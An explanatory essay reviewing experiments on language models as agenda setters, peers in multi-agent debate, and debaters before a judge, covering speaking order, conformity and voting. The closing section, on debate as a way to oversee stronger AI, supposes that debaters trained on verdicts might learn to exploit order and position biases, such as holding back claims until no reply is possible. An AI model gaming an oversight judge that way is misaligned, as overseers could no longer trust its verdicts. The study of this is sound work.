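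## An agenda setter in a committee of language models

An agenda setter can exploit its position only if it correctly predicts how the others will vote. In Fuad Ali's experiments with language models, setters often fail at this even when they can see every payoff. This result comes from the games with three representatives, in which a requester asks for a plan, the setter chooses the only offer, and the third representative only votes. One model plays all three through separate calls, with instructions in each call to get the best payoff for that representative's group.

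### Four plans and one ballot

The setter had four plans to choose from in the game where the requester vetoed an offer that would have left its group nine points worse off. The last two columns are based on the assumption that representatives vote yes only when their own group gains.

| Plan | Setter | Requester | Third group | Under unanimity | Under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | Passes | Passes |
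| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | Fails | Passes |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | Passes | Passes |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | | |

Under unanimity, the setter could have won its group at most 57 points, by proposing the other compromise, but its offer failed and left the group with 41. Putting the request to the vote would have given the group 51, and even picking one of the four plans at random would have averaged 47.5.

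The 77-point plan would have been the right choice under majority rule, or if the requester's fallback had been below 33. A poor fallback helped the Oregon school boards in a similar way.

### Majority rule and unanimity

Ali first compared the two voting rules using GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The model played 18 games under each rule, and each game had eight plans. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one plan left all three better off. The setter made an opening offer, the other two made counter-offers at the same time, and the setter then chose the final offer. Ali ran this last step twice in every game, once showing the setter only the plans the others had named and once also showing their messages. The conflict games therefore produced 24 final votes under each rule.

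Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one group with fewer points. This resembles the Baron-Ferejohn prediction that a proposer will offer benefits only to the members whose votes it needs. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. In the six games where interests were aligned, the plan that was best for all passed every time under both rules.

Across all 18 games, unanimity lowered the share of votes that left some group below its fallback by 42 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 22 to 64. It also raised the payoff of the worst-off group by about five points on a 100-point scale. But under unanimity, groups usually ended up with the fallback even when the options included a plan that helped everyone.

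All 15 deals reached under majority rule would have failed if the same ballots had needed three votes. Rerunning the games under unanimity let the setter adapt to the stricter rule, but this made little difference, producing only two deals. As setter, GPT-4.1 evidently seldom changed its offer to win the third vote. The other two representatives were also partly responsible, since they made 24 counter-offers in the conflict games under unanimity and never proposed the plan that would have helped everyone.

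Ali then replayed the conversations, this time giving the setter a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, a reminder of the number of votes needed, and an instruction to assume that representatives support gains and oppose losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, the setter chose the compromise nine times with this help and once without it. Nobody voted on the replayed offers, so they show that the help changed proposals but not whether it would change agreements.

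### A number next to each plan

The next experiments used a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba, and binding votes that had to be unanimous. Each game had four plans like those in the table above. The plan with the highest payoff for the setter always helped two groups and harmed the requester's group, while two compromise plans helped every group.

In the main experiment, Ali gave two copies of the setter the same payoffs, request and reminder that an offer needed three yes votes. Ali also gave one copy the number of groups that would gain under each plan. The table shows what the copies offered in 60 games.

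| Setter's offer | Without the counts | With the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise that the requester asked for | 4 | 17 |
| Compromise that paid the setter more | 2 | 14 |
| Plan that harmed the requester's group | 54 | 29 |

All 37 compromises passed, and the requester vetoed all 83 harmful offers. Showing the setter the counts therefore raised agreements from 6 to 31 out of 60, an increase of 42 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 59). The setter could have worked out the counts from the payoffs it already had. The model, the voting rule and the plans were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the designer's choice about what to display.

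An earlier set of 60 games had shown an even larger effect, with agreements rising from 1 to 37. But in that experiment, only the setter that saw the counts got the explanation and the repeated voting threshold. The two experiments used different games, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the reminder.

Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a setter choosing at random would have offered one of them half the time. Qwen did so in 10% of games without the counts and in 52% with them. Qwen never offered the fallback, which a random setter would have offered a quarter of the time. Even with the counts, Qwen made 29 offers that the display marked as helping only two groups, although it had been told it needed three votes.

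In 17 of the 31 successful games with counts, the setter chose the compromise that gave the requester a higher payoff, although its own preferred compromise had the same count of three, so self-interest alone doesn't explain this behaviour. Ali notes that a setter could have succeeded by picking any plan marked with a three, without predicting the votes.

The requester understood its own interests in all 60 games, each time asking for a plan that would have helped everyone. Without the counts, it then had to vote down a harmful offer in 54 of those games. A veto lets a representative stop a bad offer but not put a better one to the vote. In the game with the 77-point offer, the right to put its own request to the vote would have given the requester's group 16 points more than the veto did.

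One remedy would be to put the requester's plan to a vote automatically. Given the requests Qwen made, this would have put a mutual gain on the ballot in every game. Ali didn't run that version, and representatives might make different requests if they knew the group would vote on them.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the voters' perfect record. Before the experiment, Qwen had to pass a screening test that included rejecting all six losing offers when its vote decided the result. During the games, voters saw their own payoffs from the offer and the fallback side by side. One model played every role, all payoffs were known, and there was only one final offer. Ali also designed each experiment after seeing the failures in the previous ones, and did not statistically correct for the whole series.

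GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Next are no longer among the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol used their final offers almost perfectly in the hold-up games, so they might well find the 57-point compromise. Nobody appears to have tested them as setters in this kind of committee.

### The party that makes the final offer

An older experiment gave one party similar power but hid the payoffs. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a construction project. They have to settle five issues, with 720 possible packages. Each party has secret scores and a minimum it will accept. The company behind the project opens with its ideal package, the parties then take 24 turns in a shuffled order, and the company alone makes the final offer. A deal has to satisfy at least five parties, including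 the company and the party that funds the project.

When GPT-4 played every role and was instructed to compromise, 81% of the negotiations succeeded. Success fell to 50% when GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, played the company, which made the final offer. It fell only to 62% when GPT-3.5 instead played the parties whose interests partly matched the company's.

Instructions to be greedy had a similar effect. The table combines those results with a replication by Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*.

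| Who is greedy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| One party without the final offer | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| The company, which makes the final offer | 27% | 45% | 50% |

With all three models, success was lowest when the company was greedy. For GPT-4o mini, the drop from 55% to 45% is only two negotiations out of 20 and could easily be chance, but the drops for the other two models are much larger. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues attribute the effect to the company's veto and its right to make the final proposal. Neither set of results includes a greedy funder, which would help separate these explanations because the funder also has a veto but doesn't make the final proposal.

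The other parties had even less power than the rules suggest. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* that the agents never vote. The software counts a party as accepting whenever the final package meets its minimum, so the other five can influence the outcome only by persuading the company.

García and colleagues then removed the other five agents. The company saw only the public description of the project and the parties, and had to guess a package that enough of them would accept. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in 90% of runs when it had one call and in 80% when it could revise its guess over six calls. The full negotiation also succeeded in 80%. Each setup had only ten runs, so the difference between 80% and 90% is a single run, but the discussion had no visible benefit. The company could already infer a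 lot from the party names and issue descriptions, since an "Environmental League" will clearly oppose permanent ecological damage.

In the base game, García and colleagues found that about 80% of acceptable packages could not be improved for one party without making another worse off. Once the company can find a package that passes, its choice therefore mostly determines who benefits.

Simple rule-based agents did surprisingly well when all of them could amend the package. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues had the agents take turns changing the current package, one issue at a time in random order, until it met each agent's own minimum on that agent's turn. They reached an acceptable deal 63% of the time in the base game, compared with 55% for GPT-4o mini under the company's control. In the three other games, they succeeded 68% to 83% of the time, while GPT-4o mini succeeded 15% to 55% of the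 time. Because both the agents and the procedure differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the right to amend. A natural next test is to give the language models the same right.

### When every agent may propose

Unanimity can work poorly even when every agent can propose. In *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024), three copies of GPT-4o mini divided three goods, and each agent preferred a different one. In each of ten rounds, every agent sent messages, proposed an allocation and voted. If no proposal won enough votes, the current allocation stayed in place.

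After ten rounds, groups using majority rule had achieved 80% of the highest possible total payoff, compared with 48% under unanimity. Payoffs were more equal under unanimity, where the worst-off agent's payoff averaged 88% of the best-off agent's, compared with 64% under majority rule. The allocation stayed the same in 93% of rounds under unanimity and 71% under majority rule.

The ballot format probably made unanimity harder. Each agent had to name its favourite from a list of proposals, so for a unanimous vote all three had to pick the same one. In Ali's games, voters only had to say whether they preferred one offer to the fallback. A single agenda setter can keep good plans off the ballot, but it also spares voters from coordinating on one of several good plans.

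Another option is to rotate the right to propose. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five parties take turns offering a complete package for at most 15 rounds. An offer that got four votes, including the proposer's own, passed and ended the game. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail, but there were always at least seven packages that the other four could all accept and pass without its vote.

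With rotation, good offers reached the ballot but often failed there. Agents instructed to bargain hard rejected offers that were better than no deal because they hoped for more later. In games with two hard bargainers, where agents kept trust scores for the other parties, about 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures included an offer that all four honest parties could have accepted, but that failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting no. The same was true of up to 48% of Grok 4.1 Fast's failures. In these cases, the hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised only 0.8% of the time that its own vote would decide the result.

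Among offers that beat the voting agent's fallback, agents accepted those from parties they trusted 9 to 40 percentage points more often than those from parties they distrusted. Trusted parties may simply have made better offers, and nobody tested the same offer under different names. Sarker and colleagues also kept the order of proposers the same in every condition, so their results don't show whether it is better to propose early or late.

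The choice of model had a very large effect on how often agents reached a deal under this protocol. Without trust scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in 47% of games and Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini each did so in about 95%. Grok's rate rose to 66.5% with reasoning switched off, but its agents then often accepted deals worse than their fallback.

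## Speaking order when models debate towards a shared answer

Sarker and colleagues kept the order of proposers fixed, but Xu and colleagues reversed the speaking order in their debates towards a shared answer. The debate questions have correct answers, so we can see whose answer prevailed and whether the group was right.

### One independent answer in twelve

In a round-robin debate, the models speak one at a time in a fixed order, and each reads everything said so far. In Xu and colleagues' version, three models speak once in each of four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round becomes the group's answer. A single judge decides instead in 39.1% of the systems covered by the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026).

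The first speaker answers the question alone. The second reads that answer before giving its own, and the third reads both. Only the first of the debate's twelve messages is therefore independent of the others, and the final vote may reflect one model's opinion that the other two accepted rather than three separate opinions.

In simultaneous debate, which *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes formally, every model first answers alone. In each later round, all the models read the previous round's answers and revise their own at the same time, and they vote at the end. No model speaks first, but the prompt still has to list the earlier answers in some order.

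### Ten teams, two speaking orders

Xu and colleagues tested ten teams on multiple-choice questions, using 798 questions from four benchmarks. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash.

The influence measure covers only questions on which the two sides gave different answers on their own and the debate ended on one of those answers. It excludes the roughly 55% of questions on which the sides either ended on a third answer or gave the same answer on their own, even if they abandoned that shared answer during the debate.

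On the rest, the stronger model's answer prevailed 79.84% of the time when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Speaking first thus doubled the weaker side's share of these disagreements, from 20% to 41%. The effect varied a lot by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Influence, stronger model first | Influence, stronger model last | Accuracy, first | Accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
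| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |

On SuperGPQA, the stronger model lost most of its disagreements when it spoke last. Speaking order mattered least for algebra, possibly because a model can check an algebra answer by redoing the calculation but can't check an obscure fact that way. Nobody has tested this explanation.

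The order also mattered more when the models were close in ability. Alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 52.6% of the questions right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 44.4%. When they worked together, the stronger model won 73% of its disagreements when it spoke first and 36% when it spoke last, averaged over the four benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash, at 72.0%, had a much larger lead over GPT-4o mini, at 36.5%, and it won 92% of its disagreements when it spoke first and 80% when it spoke last. Speaking order therefore has the largest effect on whose answer wins in the teams where a designer would find it hardest to say who should go first.

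### What the order does to accuracy

Teams were right 68.78% of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 66.43% when it spoke last. This difference of 2.35 points is small compared with the 21-point gap between the models working alone, where the stronger ones averaged 62.32% and the weaker ones 41.29%. In Xu and colleagues' regression, when the stronger model spoke last, each extra point in its lead over the weaker model was associated with 0.37 points more team accuracy. Having the stronger model speak first instead of last was therefore worth about as much as widening its lead by six points.

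Speaking last could have reduced accuracy by more than it did. The speaking order changed which model's answer was adopted on about 9% of questions. If the stronger model had its usual advantage over the weaker one on those questions, accuracy should have changed by nearly four points. The change may have been smaller because the stronger model gave up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. The four-point estimate is rough because it ignores debates that ended on a third answer.

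In both speaking orders, debate did better on average than the stronger model working alone. Most of this gain came from teams with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did 9 points better than that model alone when it spoke last and 11 points better when it spoke first. Teams with Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the experiment, did about one point worse than that model alone when it spoke last and two points better when it spoke first. Debate therefore seems to have helped Gemini 3 Flash only when it spoke first, though the margins are small.

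Some of the gain from debate over a single answer may come from giving each model several chances to reconsider. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this effect by asking five copies of GPT-4o to reconsider their answers without seeing anyone else's. On questions where the copies had disagreed, 37% of the answers changed, and the accuracy of individual answers rose from 36.9% to 42.2%. Copies that saw the others' answers and reasoning reached 45.9%, so reconsidering alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. Xu and colleagues had no such control, which weakens their comparison with a single model but not their comparison between the two orders, since both had four rounds.

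### Why late speakers give way

When the stronger model speaks last, it has usually read two matching answers before giving its own. If it disagrees with them, its answer can win only if it keeps that answer and persuades at least one of the weaker models in a later round. When it speaks first, it has a majority as soon as one weaker model accepts its answer. Reversing the order therefore changes both who speaks first and how many opposing answers the stronger model sees before it responds. Xu and colleagues call the effect a first-speaker bias, but some of it could come from models' tendency to side with a majority. Placing the stronger model between the two weaker ones, or using three equally able models, would help separate these explanations.

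*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how strong that pull can be by confronting models with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Larger models, with at least 27 billion parameters, gave in 7.1% of the time, while smaller ones, with 4 billion or fewer, gave in 27.8% of the time. People in similar experiments resist much better when one ally disagrees with the majority. One ally made no such difference to the smaller models, which held out only when the wrong answer was close to losing its majority.

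A model can be much harder to sway when it can see an answer it has already given. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, also used scripted peers who agreed on a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when the experimenters hid it. A late speaker in a round robin likewise has no earlier answer of its own to see. In all four models they tested, Ni and Zou could still detect the intermediate fact behind the original answer in the internal activity of agents that had given in.

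Switching to a peer's answer sometimes corrects an error. In Hao and colleagues' study, 29.3% of agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone switched to a peer's answer after seeing the others' choices. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In a separate test with four peers, accuracy rose with the number of peers who had the right answer, from 5.6% with none to 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Since a single correct peer helped little, a stronger model that speaks after two weaker ones may struggle to bring the group to the right answer if both are wrong.

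### Making the stronger model less agreeable

If late speakers defer too easily, a prompt might fix it. Xu and colleagues kept the stronger model last and gave one side or the other instructions based on the personality trait of agreeableness. The less agreeable version saved the right answer in the example of the key. The more agreeable version tells a model to accommodate the others and favour compromise. The table shows the change in percentage points from a debate in the same order without these instructions.

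| Change | Stronger model's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Stronger model more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weaker models less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weaker models more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Stronger model less agreeable, weaker models more | +12.6 | +0.8 |
| Stronger model speaks first, no personality prompt | +21.0 | +2.3 |

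One line of instructions making the stronger model less agreeable recovered almost half the influence it lost by speaking last and about 70% of the lost accuracy. A line making it more agreeable did more damage than the change in speaking order had, and left the teams at 61.3% accuracy, slightly worse than the stronger models alone.

Giving the stronger model more influence did not always produce more correct answers. When the weaker models were also told to be agreeable, the stronger model's influence rose further, but half the gain in accuracy disappeared. Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker models have something useful to contribute, which the team loses if they simply defer. That can't be the whole explanation, because having the stronger model speak first gave it more influence than any of the prompts did and produced the highest accuracy. The researchers tested the personality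 prompts only with the stronger model speaking last, so we don't know whether making it less agreeable would improve results further when it speaks first.

A similar set of instructions about extraversion changed how much the models wrote, but it had no consistent effect on who prevailed.

The remedy also depends on knowing which model is stronger, because stubbornness helps a group only if the stubborn agent is usually right. Hao and colleagues tried to encourage independence without knowing this. They predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and prompted the top fifth to be more independent. Among those agents, harmful switches fell by 1.4 points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not improve.

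### Three studies of a different "order"

Several other studies appear to contradict the first-speaker result, partly because they use the word "order" for different things.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found that debate order, meaning the order in which agents discussed the characters in a logic puzzle, made no significant difference. Each character always lied, always told the truth, or could do either. The agents first worked out every character's role alone, then discussed the characters one by one, revising their answers as they went, and finally voted on each role. Wu and colleagues did not test the effect of which agent spoke first.

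Their regression on 745 puzzles is good evidence that starting accuracy matters. Other things being equal, a team that began with 10 points more accuracy finished with about 6 points more. The estimated effects of discussion order (3.5 points) and of a second pass through the characters (1.9 points) were not statistically significant. But the uncertainty around the order estimate runs from about zero to seven points, which includes an effect as large as the 2.3 points that Xu and colleagues found, so the regression is only weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

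In the puzzles, models also differed widely in how often they resisted a wrong majority. When most of the team was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite corrected itself in as few as 3.6% of cases, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4%.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) tested all six speaking orders for three agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. All three ran Llama 3.2, a small Meta model. They gave opening statements, argued for ten rounds and then gave closing statements, while another model scored their attitudes from 1 to 7. Speaking order had a significant effect on average attitudes in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. Early on, all three agents leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did.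 This difference had mostly disappeared by the closing statements.

These debates have no correct answer, so the result only concerns attitudes. The agents' roles may explain why the effect faded. A Republican agent has an assigned position to return to, however the debate opened. Xu and colleagues' agents had no assigned position, and in a pilot their agreement rose sharply over the first few rounds and then levelled off. Once all three models agree on the first speaker's answer, no model is left to propose another, so more rounds are unlikely to help.

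*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that answers placed last had an advantage. In its debates, ten copies of a model answered a question independently, then read one another's answers in a set sequence before revising. Putting the correct answers last raised accuracy on logical deduction from 41.2% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model tested. The gain was 3.2 points for GPT-4o mini and zero for Qwen-Plus, a larger Alibaba model.

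Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of position in a more extreme test. They collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to each of three puzzles and showed all 80 to Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of runs in which the debate ended on the right answer.

| Puzzle | Correct solutions last | Incorrect solutions last | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven vehicles by age | 94% | 0% | 56% |
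| Seven fruits by price | 100% | 4% | 44% |
| Seven books on a shelf | 78% | 2% | 14% |

The model read the same 80 solutions in each column, and for these three puzzles their order almost completely determined the outcome. However, few real debates involve a list this long or a model this small. Hao and colleagues found that the order of the other agents' answers had little effect when five copies of GPT-4o answered graduate science questions.

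### Speaking first and appearing last

Speaking first and appearing last can both be advantages because they take effect at different stages. In a round robin, the first answer changes what the other models write. In Zhang and colleagues' debates, every answer was written before any were read, so position could only affect how a reader weighed the finished list. Small models gave more weight to the end of it.

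Both effects can occur in the same debate. The last speaker in a round robin also has the most recent message when the next round begins, but this is useful only if that message contains a different answer. If the last speaker has already adopted the others' answer, its message just reinforces that answer. In the debate about the key, the stronger model spoke last and converted both partners once its prompt had made it state its own answer.

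A judge who compares two finished arguments is in the same position as Zhang and colleagues' readers, and may have a position bias too.

### Independent first answers

The obvious remedy is to have every model answer alone before it reads the others' answers. The stronger model's answer then enters the discussion whenever that model speaks. Ni and Zou's experiment suggests that each model's prompt should also keep including its own first answer. Xu and colleagues didn't run their teams this way, so we don't know how much of the 21-point effect would remain.

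Even when models answer independently, the order in which their answers are listed still has an effect. A designer can shuffle the list separately for each model and each round so that no participant always gets the best place. This should make a debate fairer but not more accurate, since Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between random and fixed orders.

They also tried to get the benefit of putting correct answers last without knowing which answers were correct, by putting the answer that agrees most with the others at the end. This usually improved on ordinary debate, but not always on a simple vote. On logical deduction, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.0% with ordinary debate, 85.2% with the new order and 86.8% with a vote, which takes the most common of several sampled answers.

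### Voting without a debate

If voting on independent answers works as well as debate, a group of models can avoid the problem of speaking order by skipping the debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. In the debates, the models spoke simultaneously and voted at the end.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
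| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five independent answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the advantage of voting came entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods tied at about 73%. For Llama, voting was still 2.5 points ahead of debate without arithmetic. Debate was better on some benchmarks, such as commonsense questions for Qwen, but more rounds of debate lowered the average score for both models.

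Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how agents update their beliefs. Suppose each of five agents holds 3 units of belief in the right answer and 2 in a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. After reading all five answers, including its own, each agent adds one unit for every answer it has seen. On average it sees three right answers and two wrong ones, which gives it 6 units against 4, so its probability of being right is still 0.6. If it happens to see four right answers, that probability rises to 0.7, and if it sees only two, it falls to 0.5, but these gains and losses cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, a martingale.

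When each of five agents is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time because it combines independent answers. After one round of debate, the vote's accuracy falls to 66.7%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have read the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

The model leaves out what speaking order affects. It gives every answer equal weight regardless of position, and it treats good arguments as no more persuasive than bad ones. It also assumes that an agent's beliefs match the average beliefs of the agents it listens to, which isn't true when a weaker model reads a stronger one. Under different assumptions, debate can beat a vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares Choi and colleagues' result with a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that interaction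 can improve on the initial majority answer under certain conditions.

Hao and colleagues' results support the case for voting, at least among copies of one model. On 4,900 questions, a vote on the first answers from copies of GPT-4o was right 76.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.35% after each copy reconsidered alone, and was also 77.35% after the copies read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 group answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more text.

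By contrast, agents solved more of Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles after debating. A vote on their first answers solved 17.3% of the four-character puzzles, compared with 69.3% after the debate. With eight characters, the figures were 3.3% and 36.0%. The discussion took the agents through the puzzle one character at a time, which may have helped them more than their partners' opinions did. A supervising model such as GPT-5 also broke any ties in the final vote. The study had no control group that went through the same steps alone, so we can't tell how much the debate itself added.

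Voting would also have been a poor remedy in Xu and colleagues' teams. Two of the three members were copies of the same weaker model, running on a setting that removes most randomness, so they would usually have given the same answer and outvoted the stronger model. A plain vote would therefore have scored not far above the weaker models' 41%, while the debate scored at least 66% in either order. Debate allows a minority to persuade the majority, which a vote on first answers does not. If the designer knows which model is stronger, the main alternative to debate is to ask that model alone, perhaps several times.

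Choi and colleagues looked for ways to protect good answers during debate. In one version, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority had to keep its answer. This raised Qwen's score after two rounds to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. In another version, any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate, which can't be done in practice because it requires the answer key. This version scored 82.9% after five rounds, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate. In many of the debates that ended on a wrong answer, an agent had given the right one earlier.

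## The last word when two models argue before a judge

Models that debate before a judge, rather than towards a shared answer, leave the verdict to someone who may know less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models try to expose each other's mistakes, and developers could train them on the judge's verdicts. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so that a judge who couldn't have found the right answer alone can still recognise it.

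When models are trained on a judge's verdicts, they are rewarded for whatever wins the debate. If judges tend to pick the side that spoke last, or the side they read first, part of that reward is unrelated to the truth.

### Two lamps

In Kovařík and Carey's "feature debate" model, two debaters who know every fact take turns revealing facts to a judge. They don't lie, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. Before the debate starts, they simultaneously name answers between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a statement is true. Each debater's payoff is how much closer the judge's final estimate is to its own answer than to the opponent's. The judge ignores the possibility that the debaters chose their facts strategically.

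Suppose the question is whether exactly one of two lamps is on. Both are on, so the true answer is no (0). Before the debate, the judge gives each lamp a 10% chance of being on, independently of the other. Each debater may reveal one fact, either about a lamp or about something irrelevant.

| What the judge has learned | Judge's probability that exactly one lamp is on |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the lamps | 18% |
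| One lamp is on | 90% |
| Both lamps are on | 0% |

One debater wants the judge to give a high estimate and the other wants a low one. If the high side speaks last, the judge's final estimate is 90%, and the low side can't prevent it. Whether the low side reveals a lamp or changes the subject, the high side responds with the other move.

If the low side speaks last, the high side won't mention a lamp, because the low side would then reveal the other one and bring the judge's estimate down to 0. Both debaters therefore talk about something else, and the judge's estimate stays at 18%.

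Reversing the order thus moves the estimate by 72 points. Kovařík and Carey prove that if chance decides the order, the best answers are those between the two estimates, here 0.18 and 0.90. They also prove that when both debaters give such answers, the second speaker gains the distance between the answers and the first loses the same amount. For answers of 0.18 and 0.90, that amount is 0.72. The true answer is outside this range. A debater who answers 0 against an opponent who answers 0.18 loses by 0.18 in either order.

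### When the order makes no difference

More turns would solve the problem with the lamps. If each debater could reveal two facts, the low side could show both lamps by itself, and the judge would end at 0 whoever spoke last. In this model, the truth always wins if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, but most real questions depend on too many facts for that.

The order also stops mattering when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, so each counts for the same amount whatever else the judge has heard. The lamp facts are not independent, because the second reverses the meaning of the first. Suppose instead that the question is whether a used car is sound, and the judge starts at even odds. Three facts favour the car and multiply the odds by 4, 3 and 2. Four facts count against it and divide the odds by 3, 2, 2 and 2. Each debater has two turns and uses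 its two strongest facts, so the odds become 12 to 6, or a 67% chance that the car is sound, in either order.

Kovařík and Carey's rule of thumb, which treats a large change in payoffs after a reversal as a warning sign, correctly flags the lamp debate. The best answers span a range of 0.72, so at least one must be wrong by 0.36 or more, and the answer of 0.90 is wrong by 0.90. The car debate passes the check, but the judge still reaches the wrong answer, because all seven facts together would leave the odds even.

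### An extra reply and a place on the page

One advantage of speaking second is having more chances to reply. In a debate with three rounds of sequential turns, the second debater can answer all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first can answer only two because the second debater's closing speech ends the debate. This is the only kind of order effect in feature debate.

The judge also has to read one side before the other, and it may give more weight to the side it reads first or to the one it reads last. This position bias comes only from the judge's reading, so it can occur even if neither debater has replied to the other. Kovařík and Carey mention that anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first information received, could favour the first speaker in real debates.

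An experimenter can separate the two by using simultaneous turns. Each debater writes a round's speech without seeing the other's, so the experimenter can show the judge either side first without changing a word. If the verdict changes, the cause must be the reading order or randomness in the judge. If the question has only two possible answers, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

The speeches in a sequential debate can't be swapped, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out. The second debater responds to the first, so after a swap the judge would read answers to arguments it hasn't seen yet. An experimenter has to run a new debate with the roles reversed, and that changes the arguments as well as the order.

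### Does the second speaker win?

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared sequential and simultaneous turns, using models that are now several generations old. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions in reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and other subjects before judges ranging from Gemma 7B, a small Google model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The paper found no significant difference between the two kinds of turn.

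Judge accuracy, the study's main measure, is not very sensitive to a last-mover advantage. If the correct side speaks second in half the debates, the advantage raises accuracy in those and lowers it in the rest. Counting how often the second speaker won would be a better test.

Other results from the same study do suggest that replies made little difference to these judges, who sometimes failed to use good ones. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Kenton and colleagues also examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

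Carro and colleagues did find an advantage for the second speaker. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won significantly more often than chance.

The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most and least persuasive of the four models, probably because o3 won so often that the order could change few results. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' debates among peers, speaking order mattered most between models of similar ability.

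There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The questions have no correct answers, so a win for the second speaker isn't an error, and the debaters' choice of sides may have affected the result. Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then chose which side to defend. Models often chose the side that this imaginary judge would like. The real judge was told to be objective, and over the twelve sequential debates on a question it picked the same side 86% of the time on average, whichever model defended it. If the model that chose its side also opened the debate, which seems likely from the design, first speakers may often have defended the side that the real judge liked less. Assigning sides at random would remove this explanation.

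Neither study trained its debaters to win. The theory is about debaters who exploit every turn, but these models were only told to argue persuasively. A model rewarded for winning might learn to save its boldest claim until its opponent can't reply. A small last-mover advantage among untrained debaters is therefore weak evidence that trained ones would have none.

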